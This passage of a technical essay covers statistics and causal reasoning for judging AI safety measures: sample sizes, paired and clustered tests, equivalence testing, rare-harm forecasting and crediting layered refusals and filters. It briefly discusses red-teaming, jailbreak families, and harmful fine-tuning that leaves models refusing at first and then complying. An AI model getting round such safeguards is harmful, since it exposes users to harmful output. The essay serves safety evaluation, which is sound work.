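Kaur also asks how much a clean result, meaning a run of trials without a failure, should change someone's opinion about which of two harm rates is true. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% has a 7.4% chance of getting through 520 trials without a failure, and one with a rate of 1% has a 0.5% chance, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers the two rates equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe model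 is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would need 915 trials without a failure to accept 0.5% over 1%, and about 92,000 to accept 0.005% over 0.01%.

Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% over 520 prompts, and calculates that a test with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with exactly one. Both results favour the lower rate. Even one failure favours it by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate would usually produce about five failures. The calculation therefore does not show that a test with no failures can outweigh evidence of danger.

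### When a failed attack is evidence

The same reasoning applies to red-teaming, in which people or programs actively try to make a model misbehave. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. After the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If a fixed set of prompts elicits harm in 0.1% of trials on unsafe models and 0.05% on safe ones, Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 trials without a harmful response to provide as much evidence. If the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, a failed attempt multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If it succeeds equally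 often against both, a failed attempt doesn't change the odds. These attack success rates are hypothetical.

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack would have been more likely to succeed against an unsafe model. The obvious way to check this for a safety measure is to run the same attack on the untreated model.

A hundred messages from one expert count as a single trial if the expert chooses each message in light of the last reply. A second trial requires a fresh start, with another expert or with no knowledge carried over from the first.

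### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The sample sizes above apply when each model receives its own random set of prompts. If both models receive the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt and often needs fewer prompts. Suppose that, of 1,000 shared prompts, the untreated model fails on 10 and the treated model fails on 4, including 3 on which both fail.

| | Treated model safe | Treated model harmful |
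|---|---|---|
| **Untreated model safe** | 989 | 1 |
| **Untreated model harmful** | 7 | 3 |

The models had the same outcome on 992 prompts, which don't show which model is safer. On the other eight, the untreated model alone failed seven times and the treated model alone failed once. If the measure had no effect, either model would be equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these eight prompts, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1, in either direction, would be 18/256, or about 0.07. This is the exact McNemar test. Ignoring the pairing and comparing 10 failures with 4 would give a p-value of about 0.18.

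Pairing strengthens the evidence, but the result still misses the usual 5% significance threshold. The common normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.03 for the same data, which would meet the threshold, but the exact test is more trustworthy with only eight informative prompts.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that pairing reduces the variance of the difference more when the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. In the example above, the reduction is about 43%. The most favourable case is a measure that prevents some of the untreated model's failures and adds none of its own. A tester could then detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with about 1,600 prompts instead of 4,670. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed. A filter added to a finished model is likely to be close to the most favourable case,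 while two separately trained models may share fewer failures.

### More responses, and prompts that resemble each other

Testers can also collect several responses to each prompt. Miller divides the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from randomness in the responses:

variance = [variance between prompts + (average variance within a prompt) / K] / n,

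where n is the number of prompts and K the number of responses to each. More responses shrink only the second part. If every prompt has the same 1% chance of producing harm, ten responses to one prompt are as informative as one response to each of ten prompts. If 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do, the extra responses are worthless.

Lowering the temperature also makes responses less random, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. For example, if a prompt leads to a harmful response 1% of the time at the normal temperature, the model may never give that response at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most probable next word. The test would then record no harm for that prompt.

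Prompts often come in groups, such as 10 rewordings of one request, and a model that fails on one rewording is more likely to fail on the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. Miller found a much larger effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large once he took the groups into account. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The true errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

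Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%, 95% confidence interval 0.33% to 3.09%), the model produced a response that the judge found more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, and the harm rate per response matters because users receive individual responses. Readers can't calculate that rate because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

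For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the independent unit may be a whole family of attacks. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that add a written risk assessment to a request before a model sees it. Each combination of test set, model, filter and attack family had 100 to 520 prompts, but there were only five families. To test whether the filters narrowed the gap between how unsafe the models' reasoning was and how unsafe their final answers were, the researchers counted each family as one observation. All 24 comparisons went in the expected direction, but only one had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers acknowledged that five observations gave these tests little power.

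All of these corrections can be made with existing mathematics. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that applies paired and clustered methods to model evaluations, and describes all of its statistical routines as decades old.

### Bayesian estimates

When failures are few, a tester may prefer to report how probable various effects are rather than whether the result passes a threshold. Bayesian methods do this by combining the data with a prior, meaning how plausible each effect seemed before the test.

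Suppose the untreated model fails in 10 of 1,000 trials and the treated model fails in 5 of another 1,000. An exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.30. If the tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible for each model, there is an 89% probability that the treated model has the lower rate, and a 45% probability that its rate is less than half the untreated model's. These probabilities are easier to use in a decision than a p-value, and they show how much doubt remains.

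However, this prior gives practically no probability to an effect of exactly zero. Suppose the tester knows from experience that only one in ten proposed measures halves the harm rate and the other nine do nothing. A result of 10 failures against 5 is about 2.3 times as likely if the measure halves the rate as if it does nothing. The probability that this measure works rises from 10% to only about 21%. Both calculations are correct for their priors, so a tester should publish the prior and show how the conclusion changes under other reasonable ones.

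### Recording more than safe or harmful

A yes-or-no judgement doesn't record how likely a safe response was. Two prompts may both get safe responses even though one had a 99.99% chance of getting one and the other only 80%. Testers who can see a model's probabilities can record those instead. Miller shows that for questions answered in a single token, this removes the randomness of the response. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, it cuts the variance by two-thirds compared with sampling one answer per question.

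*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measured a graded outcome of this kind to test SAFEHOLD, a defence for companies that let customers train a model on their own data. During that training, SAFEHOLD keeps the model's first word on eight harmful requests close to what it would originally have been, and trains the model on a complete refusal. The outcome was the total probability, for each request, that the model would begin with one of 22 common refusal openings. In one Qwen model, the total was 0.86 before training on harmful data, 0.05 after it, and 0.59 after the same training with SAFEHOLD. Across five models, the defence recovered between 63% and 83% of the lost probability. A measure like this could reveal a change in a model that is already almost always safe, even when counting failures would show no difference.

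But a model can begin with a refusal and then comply. Another experiment in the same study used 32 requests for which a model trained on harmful data had at least a 0.9 probability of opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, the response went on to provide harmful content.

Before any harmful training, all five models were less likely to open with a refusal with SAFEHOLD than without it, so the graded outcome rated the defended models as less safe than the originals. Yet harmful requests for code succeeded 23% of the time on average with SAFEHOLD and 52% of the time against the original models. The two measurements used different prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a tester should not assume that a higher chance of opening with a refusal means less harm. Before relying on a graded outcome, the tester should check on harder prompts that it tracks actual harm.

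Judges can also grade the severity of a response. Xu and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks got past a Qwen reasoning model's refusals 88% of the time without a filter and 70% of the time with their simpler filter. Average severity fell much further, from 2.77 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 5. The success rate counted any response without refusal wording, so many of the remaining "successes" probably contained little harm. But in an average, many small improvements can hide a few severe failures.

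### Showing that an effect is negligible

As in drug trials, finding no significant difference does not show that two arms are equivalent. Suppose the treated and untreated models each fail on 5 of 520 separate prompts. The estimated effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1.2 percentage points to an equal increase. The result is therefore compatible with a measure that prevents nearly all the harm.

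A tester can use equivalence testing to show that an effect is negligible. As in a non-inferiority trial, the tester sets a margin in advance, which here is the largest effect in either direction that would not matter. The tester then runs two one-sided tests. One must reject the hypothesis that the measure lowers harm by at least the margin, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it raises harm by at least the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the effect to lie entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

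Suppose the margin is 0.25 percentage points. Depending on the interval, the tester can draw different conclusions:

| 90% interval for the reduction in harm, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | The measure reduces harm by an amount that matters |
| 0.05 to 0.6 | It reduces harm, but perhaps by a negligible amount |
| −0.1 to 0.15 | Any effect is negligible |
| −0.9 to 1.1 | The test cannot settle the question |

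Showing that an effect is negligible usually takes more data than detecting a useful one. If both models have a harm rate of 1%, a tester needs about 27,000 separate prompts per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within 0.25 percentage points. A wider margin would require fewer prompts but could make the conclusion meaningless. With a margin of 2 points, even a measure that prevented every failure would count as negligible, because the harm rate can fall by only 1 point.

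*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests to look for changes in a model's behaviour. It adapts an earlier method that fixed its margins in advance, compared the models on the same questions, and included positive controls. Like *Phantom Gains*, the earlier method also compared one model with itself.

### Harm too rare to count

If harm occurs once in 10,000 responses, even a single failure takes about 10,000 trials on average. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces this cost with importance sampling. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. They sample from this version and weight each response by

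probability of the response from the original model / probability of the response from the unsafe version.

Suppose 10% of responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times less probable from the original model. The estimated harm rate of the original model is then 10% × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. The study estimates rates of about this size for individual prompts from only 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and probabilities. It can also underestimate the harm rate if the original model can cause harm in ways that the unsafe version almost never does.

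That still leaves prompts that nobody has tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the most dangerous prompts among tens of thousands from a sample of a few hundred. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a particular harmful output, and converted it to a score,

score = −log(−log p).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should fall in a straight line as that score increases. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extended it to estimate, for example, the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

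The researchers tested their forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to estimate the risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were that close, and 34% were too low. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword instead of all harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses, the researchers correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous prompt would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

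The same study shows how tiny probabilities accumulate. If each prompt i produces harm with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have an independent one in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. This assumption fails when people change their requests in response to the model's answers, which the study did not test. The study also did not extrapolate to deployments more than 1,000 times larger than the test, and it gave no margins of error for individual forecasts. Because each forecast depends on ten prompts, a different sample could change it considerably.

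A developer could make separate forecasts for the untreated and treated models and compare them. If a measure made severe failures 1,000 times rarer, the comparison would probably show it. It could not reliably detect a halving, because each forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten. Using the same prompts for both models might cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

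## Did the safeguard prevent harm in a particular case?

With enough trials, a tester can show that a safety measure lowers the average harm rate without knowing which safe outputs depended on it. But a developer or a court may ask about a single case, such as whether safety training prevented harm when a model refused a user's harmful request.

In the simplest form of the philosopher David Lewis's test, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, a measure prevented harm in a particular case if harm would have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits.

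The test requires working out what would have happened without the safeguard. Collins, Hall and Paul, in their introduction to the 2004 collection *Causation and Counterfactuals*, suggest taking the state of the world when the supposed cause occurred, changing it just enough to remove that cause, and letting events continue under the same laws of nature. This method works well for a filter, which an engineer could have switched off just before the request arrived. It works less well for safety training, which ended long before the request. A tester has to imagine a different model answering, and the conclusion can depend on which untreated model they choose.

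The simple test can give the wrong answer even when we know what would have happened without the safeguard. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepted that an effect does not always depend on its cause, because sometimes a backup would have produced the same effect.

### The catcher and the wall

Michael McDermott's *Redundant causation* (1995) gives the standard example for prevention. A fielder catches a ball in front of a high, thick wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the window from breaking?

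Lewis found good reasons both for and against saying that the fielder kept the window safe. The fielder and the wall together kept it safe, and the ball never reached the wall, so the fielder must have done it. But the window was never in danger, because the wall would have stopped the ball if the fielder hadn't.

John Collins replied that our answer depends on how far-fetched we find the possibility of the ball getting past the wall. Lewis fitted this suggestion into his own theory, in which causes work through chains. The catch certainly causes the ball to be absent from the space behind the fielder's hand. If we take seriously the possibility that the ball would fly over the wall or smash through it, that absence keeps the window intact and the catch protected it, but if we dismiss that possibility, the catch made no difference. Lewis thought a theory should allow both answers, since people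 can reasonably take either view.

A case with the same structure seems different when the backup is less reliable than a wall. In an example from Ned Hall, two fighter pilots, Billy and Hillary, escort a bomber. Billy shoots down an attacker, and Hillary would have done so if he had failed. Hall held that Billy's action was a cause of the successful bombing, just as it would have been if Hillary had not been there. Lewis considered this view defensible for anyone willing to imagine the attacker escaping both pilots.

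Suppose a model refuses a harmful request, and a filter on its outputs would have blocked a harmful answer. The refusal corresponds to the catch and the filter to the wall, but a tester can measure the filter's reliability, unlike the wall's strength. If the filter misses one harmful output in ten, the refusal removed a 10% chance of harm. If it misses one in a million, the refusal made almost no difference to the user's safety, although the refusal still stopped the harm.

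### When both safeguards act

The catcher example is a case of pre-emption, in which one potential cause acts before another can. In overdetermination, several causes operate, each sufficient on its own. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots. The same happens with safeguards when two filters inspect an output at the same time and both block it. Neither filter passes the but-for test, because the other would have blocked the output anyway.

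Lewis thought it unclear whether each of two such factors is a cause or only their combination is, but he ruled out calling one a cause and not the other. In the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer's terms, an individualist says that each filter prevented the harm, and a collectivist says that only the pair did. They agree on how the filters operated and on what would have happened if one or both had been absent.

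### Halpern and Pearl's account of backups

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a formal test that can distinguish a cause from its backup. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, represent a case with variables and equations. For a request that the model would answer harmfully if it did not refuse, let R be 1 if the model refuses, F be 1 if the output filter is on, B be 1 if the filter blocks an output, and S be 1 if the user receives nothing harmful. Then

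B = F and not R

S = R or B.

In the case above, the model refused and the filter was on but had nothing to block, so R = 1, F = 1, B = 0 and S = 1.

Roughly, a factor counts as a cause if it meets four conditions:

- The factor and the effect both occurred.
- There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which the effect depends on the factor.
- With the factor in place, the effect still occurs under that contingency, even if we return any of the variables between them to their actual values.
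- The factor has no unnecessary parts.

By this test, the refusal prevented the harm and the idle filter did not. If we imagine the filter switched off, the user is safe when the model refuses and unsafe when it does not. Safety depends on the filter only if we imagine that the model did not refuse. But the filter in fact blocked nothing, and if we return B to its actual value of 0 in that imagined case, the user receives the harmful output even with the filter on.

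This result depends on including B. In a model with only R, F and S, the refusal and the filter play identical roles, and both count as causes. Halpern and Pearl conclude that anyone who claims one potential cause acted instead of another needs a variable that would differ between the two cases. In a shooting, that variable might be which side the bullet entered. A company that wants to know which safeguard stopped a harmful request should therefore record what each one did, as well as whether the user received anything harmful.

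The account also reproduces the disagreement about the catcher. The catch is a cause of the window's safety if we allow for the possibility that the wall is absent, but not if we take the wall for granted. Halpern and Pearl accept that this choice is partly subjective, and think people should argue openly about which possibilities belong in the model.

According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Halpern's later, modified definition holds other variables fixed only at their actual values. The refusal still counts as a cause, because safety depends on it when we hold fixed the fact that the filter blocked nothing. The result changes when two filters both block an output. Under the original definition, each filter is a cause because we may imagine the other one absent, but under the modified definition the other filter has to keep blocking, so only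 the pair counts as a cause. In this case, the original definition agrees with individualism and the modified one with collectivism.

The formal work has not ended the dispute. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in this tradition both violate a principle that follows from the ordinary meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination".

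### How probable is it that the measure made the difference?

A tester often can't settle a single case but can estimate how likely it is that the measure mattered. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, study two quantities for this purpose. For a safety measure, they are:

probability of necessity = P(unsafe without the measure | treated and safe)

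probability of sufficiency = P(safe with the measure | untreated and unsafe).

The probability of necessity is the chance that a safe output from the treated model would have been unsafe without the measure. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the measure would have made an unsafe output from the untreated model safe.

In the running example, the untreated model fails on 10 of 1,000 requests and the treated model on 5. Suppose for now that each request has a fixed outcome with each model. Then there are four types of request, and the two failure counts do not determine how many there are of each.

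| Type of request | If the measure never causes harm | If it causes as much harm as the counts allow |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with or without the measure | 990 | 985 |
| Unsafe with or without the measure | 5 | 0 |
| Unsafe without it, safe with it | 5 | 10 |
| Safe without it, unsafe with it | 0 | 5 |

Each column has 10 failures without the measure and 5 with it. In the first, the measure prevents 5 of the 10 failures. In the second, it prevents all 10 but causes failures on 5 other requests. Medical statisticians would call the requests where the measure prevents a failure "responders", and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that responders' share of all cases is the probability that the treatment is both necessary and sufficient.

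The probability of necessity is the number of rescued requests divided by the treated model's 995 safe outputs, which is 0.50% in the first column and 1.01% in the second. The probability of sufficiency is the number of rescued requests divided by the untreated model's 10 failures, which is 50% and 100% respectively.

Tian and Pearl derive these limits in general. Let s₁ be the share of safe outputs with the measure and s₀ the share without it. If there is no confounding, meaning that the treated and untreated cases are otherwise comparable,

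max(0, s₁ − s₀) / s₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(s₁, 1 − s₀) / s₁

max(0, s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(s₁, 1 − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

With s₁ = 0.995 and s₀ = 0.99, the bounds are about 0.5% to 1% for necessity and 50% to 100% for sufficiency. Narrowing them requires information beyond these two rates.

An exact value requires a second assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Here it means that the measure never turns a safe case into an unsafe one. Both probabilities then equal their lower bounds, so the measure caused about 0.5% of the treated model's safe outputs and would have corrected 50% of the untreated model's failures.

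Monotonicity is plausible for a filter that can only replace an output with a refusal. It is much less plausible for safety training, which can change every response and could make responses to some kinds of request more dangerous. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) also warns that monotonicity may not hold in practice. A tester who can't justify assuming monotonicity should report the bounds.

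### Why 0.5% and 50% can both be right

Under monotonicity, the two figures describe the same five requests, which are a tiny share of the 995 safe outputs with the measure and half of the 10 failures without it. A developer who credits the measure for a particular safe output is very probably wrong, because the untreated model would almost certainly have been safe too. If the developer instead picks one of the untreated model's failures and says the measure would have prevented it, the claim has an even chance of being right.

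The second figure matters when someone is harmed after a company left out a safety measure. The omission is then the supposed cause and the harm is the effect, so the probability that the omission was necessary for the harm equals the measure's probability of sufficiency. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held an exposure responsible for an injury if it more than doubled the risk. Without confounding, an increase that large implies that the exposure was more likely than not necessary for the injury. In the running example, omitting the measure exactly doubles the harm rate, so the case is at that threshold.

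Experiments alone can also greatly understate the probability for a particular group. In one of Tian and Pearl's invented examples, a man chooses to take a drug and dies. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, so the trial's lower bound on the probability that the drug caused his death is only 12.5%. Among 2,000 people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users die. The trial suggests that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug, which is 28 people in a group of 2,000. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the drug must have caused the man's death.

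A company could combine data in the same way if it chooses at random whether to filter some requests and lets staff decide for others, provided both groups come from the same population of requests.

### Running the same prompt again

A tester can run the same prompt many times on both the treated and the untreated model, whereas a doctor can't rerun a patient's illness without the treatment. The repeated runs show how harm is distributed across prompts, which the overall rates do not. In each of the invented cases below, the overall harm rate is 1% for the untreated model and 0.5% for the treated one.

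| Pattern over 1,000 prompts | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts always produce harm without the measure. The measure fixes five and changes no others. | 0.5% | 50% |
| Ten prompts always produce harm without the measure. The measure fixes all ten but makes five others always produce harm. | 1% | 100% |
| Every prompt has a 1% chance of producing harm without the measure and a 0.5% chance with it. | 0.5% to 1% | 50% to 100% |

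With one run per prompt, the second and third patterns can look the same. In both, the untreated model fails on about ten prompts and the treated model fails on about five others. If the third pattern is the true one, the measure made every prompt safer and the five failures were bad luck, as repeated runs will show. A tester who runs each prompt only once might wrongly conclude that the measure made those five prompts dangerous.

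Repeated runs can also narrow the bounds. The tester estimates each prompt's harm rate with and without the safeguard, works out the lowest and highest possible share of rescued runs for that prompt, and averages each bound over all prompts. This range is never wider than the one from the overall rates, and in the first two patterns it shrinks to a single value. When harm is rare, this method needs many runs, because a prompt that gives 300 safe responses out of 300 could still have a harm rate of 1%.

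In the third pattern, no number of runs will narrow the range, because the outcome depends on chance rather than on the prompt. Tian and Pearl's reasoning works best when the uncertainty is about fixed but unknown facts, such as a patient's genes, which stay the same whether or not the patient takes a drug. A language model's random choices differ from run to run, so rerunning the untreated model shows how often it fails on a prompt, but not what it would have done on the occasion when the treated model was safe.

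A tester could try to hold chance fixed by giving both models the same random numbers. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 for each response, and the untreated model produces harm when the number is below 0.01. If the treated model produces harm when the number is below 0.005, the measure prevents half the failures and causes none. If the treated model produces harm when the number is above 0.995, the measure prevents all the original failures but causes new ones. Both rules give the same harm rate, and the choice between them is a detail of the software, so this method gives a definite answer that is partly arbitrary.

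It may be better to say only that the measure lowered the chance of a harmful response from 1% to 0.5%. Lewis considered a probabilistic version of his test, in which something is roughly a cause if the effect would have been less likely without it. But he found that raising the probability of an effect is not always enough to cause it. In his example, two terrorists place unreliable bombs on two different flights. Only the first explodes, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The second bomb made that headline more likely but did not cause it. Similarly, if two unreliable filters inspect a harmful output and only the first blocks it, both made safety more likely, but only the first prevented the harm.

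Output filters largely avoid the problem of chance, because the model has already written its response when the filter inspects it. A tester can read exactly what the user would have received without the filter. Safety training and system prompts leave no such text to read, because they affect the response from its first word.

### Testing two layers together

Developers often use several safeguards at once, so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose a company tests its safety training and an output filter in every combination, known as a factorial experiment, and finds these harm rates:

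| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safety training** | 20% | 1% |
| **With safety training** | 1% | 0.8% |

Removing either the filter or the training from the full system raises the harm rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but removing both raises it by 19.2 points. If one team tests the system without the filter and another tests it without the training, each can truthfully report that the layer it removed adds very little. If the company then removes both layers, harm becomes 25 times as common.

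For 1,000 harmful requests, the rates correspond to 200 harmful outputs with neither layer, 10 with either one alone and 8 with both. Suppose again that each request has a fixed outcome. Suppose also that adding a layer never causes harm, and that no request needs both layers to be safe. The requests then divide as follows:

| Type of request | Number |
|---|---|
| Safe with neither layer | 800 |
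| Safe if at least one layer is present | 188 |
| Safe only if the training is present | 2 |
| Safe only if the filter is present | 2 |
| Unsafe even with both layers | 8 |

Under the but-for test, each layer prevented harm in only two requests. Neither layer counts as having prevented harm in the 188, though all of them would have produced harm if both layers had been missing.

The table also shows that the two layers have mostly the same weaknesses. Each alone stops 95% of the harm. If their failures were unrelated, the filter would stop 95% of what the training missed, and the harm rate with both would be 0.05%. The actual rate is 16 times as high, because the filter also misses 8 of the 10 requests that the training misses. A second layer that failed on different requests would be more useful.

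A large difference in rates is much easier to detect than a small one. With 80% power and separate prompts for each arm, a few dozen prompts per arm are enough to distinguish 20% from 1%, while distinguishing 1% from 0.8% takes about 35,000. The number of combinations of layers switched on or off doubles with each added layer, so ten layers have 1,024 combinations. A company that can't test them all should at least test the system with no layers, with each layer alone, and with layers removed one at a time from the full system. The test with no layers is needed because, if three layers are redundant, removing any two might still seem harmless.

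### Dividing the credit

Together, the two layers lower the harm rate by 19.2 percentage points. There are several ways to divide this between them.

| Rule | Credit to training, in points | Credit to filter, in points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in harm when the layer is removed from the full system | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Fall in harm when the layer is the only one | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Average of these two figures | 9.6 | 9.6 | 19.2 |
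| Harm the layer actually stopped | 19 | 0.2 | 19.2 |

The first rule leaves most of the reduction uncredited, and the second credits most of it twice. The third is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. Its shares always add up to the total reduction, but the equal split is a convention and does not describe what happened to any request.

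The fourth rule, which follows Halpern and Pearl, credits the safeguard that actually stopped each harmful output. The model responds before the output filter inspects anything, so the training gets credit for 190 outputs and the filter for the 2 that only it can stop. If the company switched to a filter that blocks the same requests before they reach the model, the filter would get credit for 190 and the training for 2, though users would be equally safe. This rule is useful for investigating incidents but a poor guide to which layer to pay for.

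A company deciding whether to remove one layer needs the first rule, while a company that has no safeguards and can afford only one needs the second. If Hitchcock is right that there is no single causal relation, we shouldn't expect one correct way to divide the credit. A collectivist could also credit the pair jointly for the 188 requests, without dividing the credit between them.

### Does an idle backup matter?

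On most requests, the filter does not intervene, so on Halpern and Pearl's account it is not a cause of the safe output. Lewis discusses a similar case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and is ready to take control of his brain if he is about to do otherwise. Jones does what she wants on his own, so she never intervenes. Lewis concluded that Jones's own state of mind caused his behaviour and that he was responsible for it, even though he would have behaved the same way whatever his state of mind. Similarly, a model's refusal can come entirely from its training, even if a filter would have blocked a harmful answer.

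The filter is still relevant to how safe the system is, because the training may fail. Halpern and Pearl write that "causal models earn their value in abnormal circumstances". If someone found a way to stop the model from refusing, the harm rate would be 1% with the filter and 20% without it. Let q be the share of harmful requests for which the training has stopped working. The filter then reduces the harm rate by

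(1 − q) × 0.2 + q × 19 percentage points.

If q is 1%, the reduction is about 0.39 points, nearly twice what a test of the intact system would show. If q is 5%, it is about 1.1 points.

This calculation assumes that the filter works as well as before when the training is disabled. An attacker who makes the model write in code might defeat both, and the filter would then prevent little harm. Testers should therefore disable the training in the ways that attackers are likely to use, and measure the harm rate each time with the filter on and off.

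## Can a model's internal mechanism show that training mattered?

If a treated and an untreated model give the same safe outputs on every test prompt, a tester could still look for the effect of the training inside the model. Safety training changes a model's weights, and researchers with access to the model can examine those weights and the activity they produce. This would be most useful for models that are already nearly safe, because counting their harmful outputs reveals so little. But an internal change is evidence for a safety measure only if the change affects harm, and Salmon's later theory of explanation had a similar problem.

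### Salmon's processes and the blue chalk

After Salmon gave up on explaining events with probabilities alone, he argued in a 1984 book that we explain an event by showing the physical processes and interactions that led to it. He borrowed Reichenbach's test for telling causal processes from mere appearances, which is whether the process can carry a mark, a local change that persists without further interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* gives his favourite example, a spotlight rotating in the middle of a circular room. A red filter near the lamp turns the beam red all the way to the wall, so the beam is a causal process. Red cellophane on the wall colours the moving spot only while the spot crosses it, so the spot is not a causal process.

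Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, objected that this theory allows explanations to include the irrelevant factors that Salmon had used against Hempel. If a witch touches salt with her wand while casting a dissolving spell, the touch is a real physical interaction, and the theory gives no reason to leave it out of the explanation of why the salt dissolves.

In his clearest example, a pool player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and a spot of blue chalk, and the ball carries both across the table. Each is a mark in Salmon's sense, and either is enough to make the moving ball a causal process. The theory traces the shot correctly from cue to pocket, but we can't use it to show that the momentum mattered and the chalk didn't.

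Salmon had by then replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge. This excludes the colour of the chalk, but Hitchcock pointed out that the ball also carries charge and angular momentum, which do not explain the shot either. He concluded that an explanation must say which earlier features the outcome depended on. The eight ball would have gone in without the chalk, so the chalk is irrelevant. In response, Salmon revised his view in 1997 to say that an explanation needs both a connecting process and statistical relevance.

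Safety training changes many weights at once, and those changes contribute causally to each later refusal. But some of them may affect only the wording of the refusals, or nothing anyone would notice. Sham training would change the weights too, so finding that safety training altered them does not show that the alteration prevents harm. Even a change of the expected kind may not be enough, since one defence in *Acceptance Cards* passed the mechanism check but failed on fresh subjects.

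### Correlation, control and origin

Researchers report several kinds of internal finding about refusal, and they support different conclusions.

| Finding | How to test it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern of internal activity accompanies refusal | Compare the activity on requests the model refuses and requests it answers | Whether refusal depends on the pattern |
| Changing the pattern changes refusal | Strengthen or weaken the pattern and count refusals | Whether the pattern existed before the training |
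| Training created or strengthened the pattern | Repeat both tests on the untreated model | Whether the untreated model would have refused in some other way |

A tester can't credit the training without the comparison in the last row. Suppose the treated model in the running example gives safe outputs 99.5% of the time, but only 20% of the time when researchers suppress a certain pattern. That drop of 79.5 percentage points shows that the pattern matters, but not that the training created it. If suppressing the same pattern in the untreated model lowers its safe outputs from 99% to 20%, the model already had the pattern before the training, which added at most half a percentage point.

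Even if training created a new mechanism for refusing requests, that mechanism may not have made the model safer. The untreated model might have refused the same requests through an older mechanism that the new one now pre-empts. In that case, training explains how the model now refuses, but not why its harm rate is low.

### The refusal direction and its controls

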